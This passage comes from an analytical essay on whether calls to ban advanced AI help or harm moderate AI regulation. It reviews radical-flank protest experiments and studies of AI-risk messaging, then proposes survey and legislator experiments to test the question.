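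People who cite this research to justify asking for a ban are therefore wrongly applying its findings about tactics to an agenda. Campaigners for an AI ban mostly hold meetings and collect signatures. When somebody, allegedly a member of the protest group Stop AI, threatened OpenAI's San Francisco offices, both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence, according to Transformer. Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal falls between an agenda and a tactic, since he wanted states, not activists, to use force.

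The first two rows of the table come closest to the AI dispute, because they compare peaceful groups with different demands. Support for the moderates was slightly higher when they appeared alongside the group with the radical demand, by 0.22 points in one row and 1.8 in the other. If the four groups of participants were about equal in size, the margins of error are roughly 0.3 and 3.8 points, so either difference could be due to chance. Any harm to the moderates was probably small, though. In the climate experiment, a loss of more than about two points on the 100-point scale would be outside the margin of error. This is evidence against the idea that a radical demand reduces support for other groups, at least among the public.

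The radical demand did hurt the group that made it. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when its agenda was radical, about twice the fall that destructive tactics caused (3.94 to 2.99). This supports only one of Levin's two claims, because the group lost a lot of support but there was no sign of harm to its allies. The loss might be smaller for a ban on superintelligence, since few voters would have to give up anything they now use, whereas giving up meat would change most participants' diets.

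It is also too early to conclude that agendas don't matter. On the climate experiment's 100-point scale, destructive tactics made the first group seem 46 points more radical, while the radical agenda added only 26. If agendas had the same effect as tactics per point of perceived radicalism, the radical agenda would have raised support for the moderates by about 2 points. The measured effect was about 0.5 points, with a margin of error of nearly 3, so a 2-point effect is still possible.

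Simpson and colleagues point out that their design favoured a positive result. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes a contrast easier to notice, and nobody tried to convince them that the groups were the same. Opponents of AI regulation have tried to blur this kind of difference, as when Andreessen listed airstrikes alongside ordinary restrictions.

### A motorway blockade and later experiments

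In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted no new oil and gas licences, spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab, a non-profit that studies protest, had YouGov survey 1,741 people just before the campaign and 1,415 of them again soon after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased more were also more likely to become supportive of Friends of the Earth. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues published the results in a scientific journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024).

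The Just Stop Oil protest probably explains only part of the rise in support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil went up by 0.21 points, and each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 more points of support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying the two gives an expected rise of about 0.02 points, but support rose by 0.06. Everyone in Britain could see the protest, so there was no control group, and the COP27 climate summit overlapped with it. Social Change Lab credited the summit for most of a rise in support for climate policies. Awareness of Just Stop Oil had no clear link with support for those policies, and the estimate was slightly negative.

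The blockade also doesn't show how the effects of moderate and maximal demands compare. The questionnaire, *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions*, lists an end to new oil and gas licences among the policies both groups wanted, so the groups differed mainly in how they protested.

The largest experiment contradicts the positive results. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. The researchers showed some of them a protest, ranging from a peaceful march to damaged infrastructure, and compared their answers with a control group's. Extreme protests reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the reductions were larger when the protest was more extreme. A more moderate group did not benefit. If the five groups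 of participants were equal in size, the experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Simpson and his colleagues found.

Other experiments also found that the protesters themselves lose support, but results for the rest of the movement varied. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, in which extreme protest made people identify less with causes ranging from animal rights to opposition to abortion. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) covers two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which extreme protest put people off the activists but not the wider movement. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments. In one, with 485 people, about a British university's catering, a radical flank raised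 support for the moderates. In the other, with 455 people, about American fracking, its only effect was to lower support for the radicals.

### Experiments on AI messages

Experiments about AI have mostly tested warnings rather than demands. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which a total of 10,800 participants saw headlines about catastrophe, present-day harms or the benefits of AI. Reading about catastrophe did not make people less concerned about present-day harms, which worried them more than catastrophe did. This is evidence against the claim, made by critics in 2023, that talk of extinction would distract people from what companies were already doing.

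Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared 18 messages on six themes in October 2025. They showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time and asked which was most and which was least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Jobs and children ranked highest, and extinction ranked last. The method only ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether the lowest-ranked message puts people off or just persuades them less. The researchers, who work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, wrote the messages themselves, and a better extinction message might have ranked higher.

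Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which participants turned a dial to show their reaction as they listened. In July 2026 the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In August the researchers instead used a concrete example, the break-in at Hugging Face, and participants found catastrophe much more plausible. The researchers also acknowledged in the August script that the danger sounded like Hollywood, so the story may not explain the whole change. Participants in July had supported measures such as government testing and incident reports whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives liked specific measures better than "more regulation", which is a reason to make any request concrete.

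Two other studies come closer to testing a demand. In an experiment with about 1,200 Americans, fearful messages had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause, while hopeful messages increased support for regulation the most. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or something close to it rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, while among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. The book's demand for a worldwide ban evidently didn't make newcomers dismiss its warning, but people who choose to attend such an event are not typical voters.

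The AI Policy Institute poll in which mandatory standards drew voters away from a ban on more powerful AI found the same pattern for local data centres. Support for banning one fell 19 points, to 38%, when the alternative included safeguards. Nobody seems to have published the reverse test, in which people read a call for a ban on superintelligence and then judge a testing or disclosure law, or its advocates.

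### The missing experiment

Researchers could run this experiment with ordinary survey methods. They would randomly assign participants to read one of four texts: a neutral article about AI, a warning that AI could cause extinction, the same warning with a request for audits, or the same warning with a request for a ban. All participants would then read the same proposal, in which a different organisation asks for testing and incident reports. They would say how much they supported it and rate the credibility of each organisation that had made a request.

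Comparing the second and fourth groups would separate the effect of the demand from the effect of the warning, a distinction Levin cares about. The difference in how much the two groups liked the proposal would show whether the call for a ban had increased or reduced support for it. The researchers could also tell half of each group that the moderate organisation opposed a ban, to see whether it gains by distancing itself. They could wait a few weeks before showing some participants the second proposal. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, have already used the basic method with 2,142 Americans, describing AI's effects on the environment as either good or bad. The positive messages lowered support for regulation.

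To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as big as the one destructive tactics had in the flank experiments, researchers would need about 800 people in each of four groups, or 3,200 altogether. Detecting an effect half that size would take about 12,800 people, slightly more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three experiments.

### From survey panels to legislators

Even a clear result would apply mainly to voters, though legislators might be open to the same influences. Lior Sheffer and colleagues (2018) gave decision tasks to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and found them at least as prone as ordinary citizens to common errors, such as persisting with a failing plan. But the tasks didn't test reactions to campaigners, and studies of officials' views on AI are rare. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites only one earlier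 survey of American policymakers, which covered 690 local officials.

The biggest difference between these experiments and lobbying is that legislators remember past requests. A student will probably never see the recruiter again, but a senator may meet the same lobbyist for ten years. Ricky Wong and Susan Howard (2018) studied the door-in-the-face technique over repeated negotiations and found that negotiators who used it lost trust. A legislator who has seen a group ask for a ban and settle for a report three times will learn to treat its demands as bluffs. This is less of a problem for campaigners who sincerely want a ban, because they would keep asking for one after winning the report.

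Legislators also tend to hear from radical and moderate groups weeks or months apart, and to hear from lobbyists who say the groups are all the same. Simpson and his colleagues thought both conditions could weaken the benefit to moderates or reverse it, so their results are least reliable for legislatures, the setting that worries Levin most. But legislators and their staff often know the individual groups, which should make it harder to blame someone lobbying for audits for what Yudkowsky wrote.

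Two real organisations could test this with American state legislators. The first would email half of them a request for a ban and the other half a request for audits. A month later, the second would offer all of them a briefing on incident reporting and compare the two halves' reply rates. If 10% of legislators normally replied, detecting a fall to 8% would take about 3,200 people in each half, or 6,400 of the roughly 7,400 state legislators in the United States. If Levin is right, the request for a ban would also damage the cause with half of the legislators, so the organisations would be wise to try the test in a few states first and accept that they could detect only a large effect.
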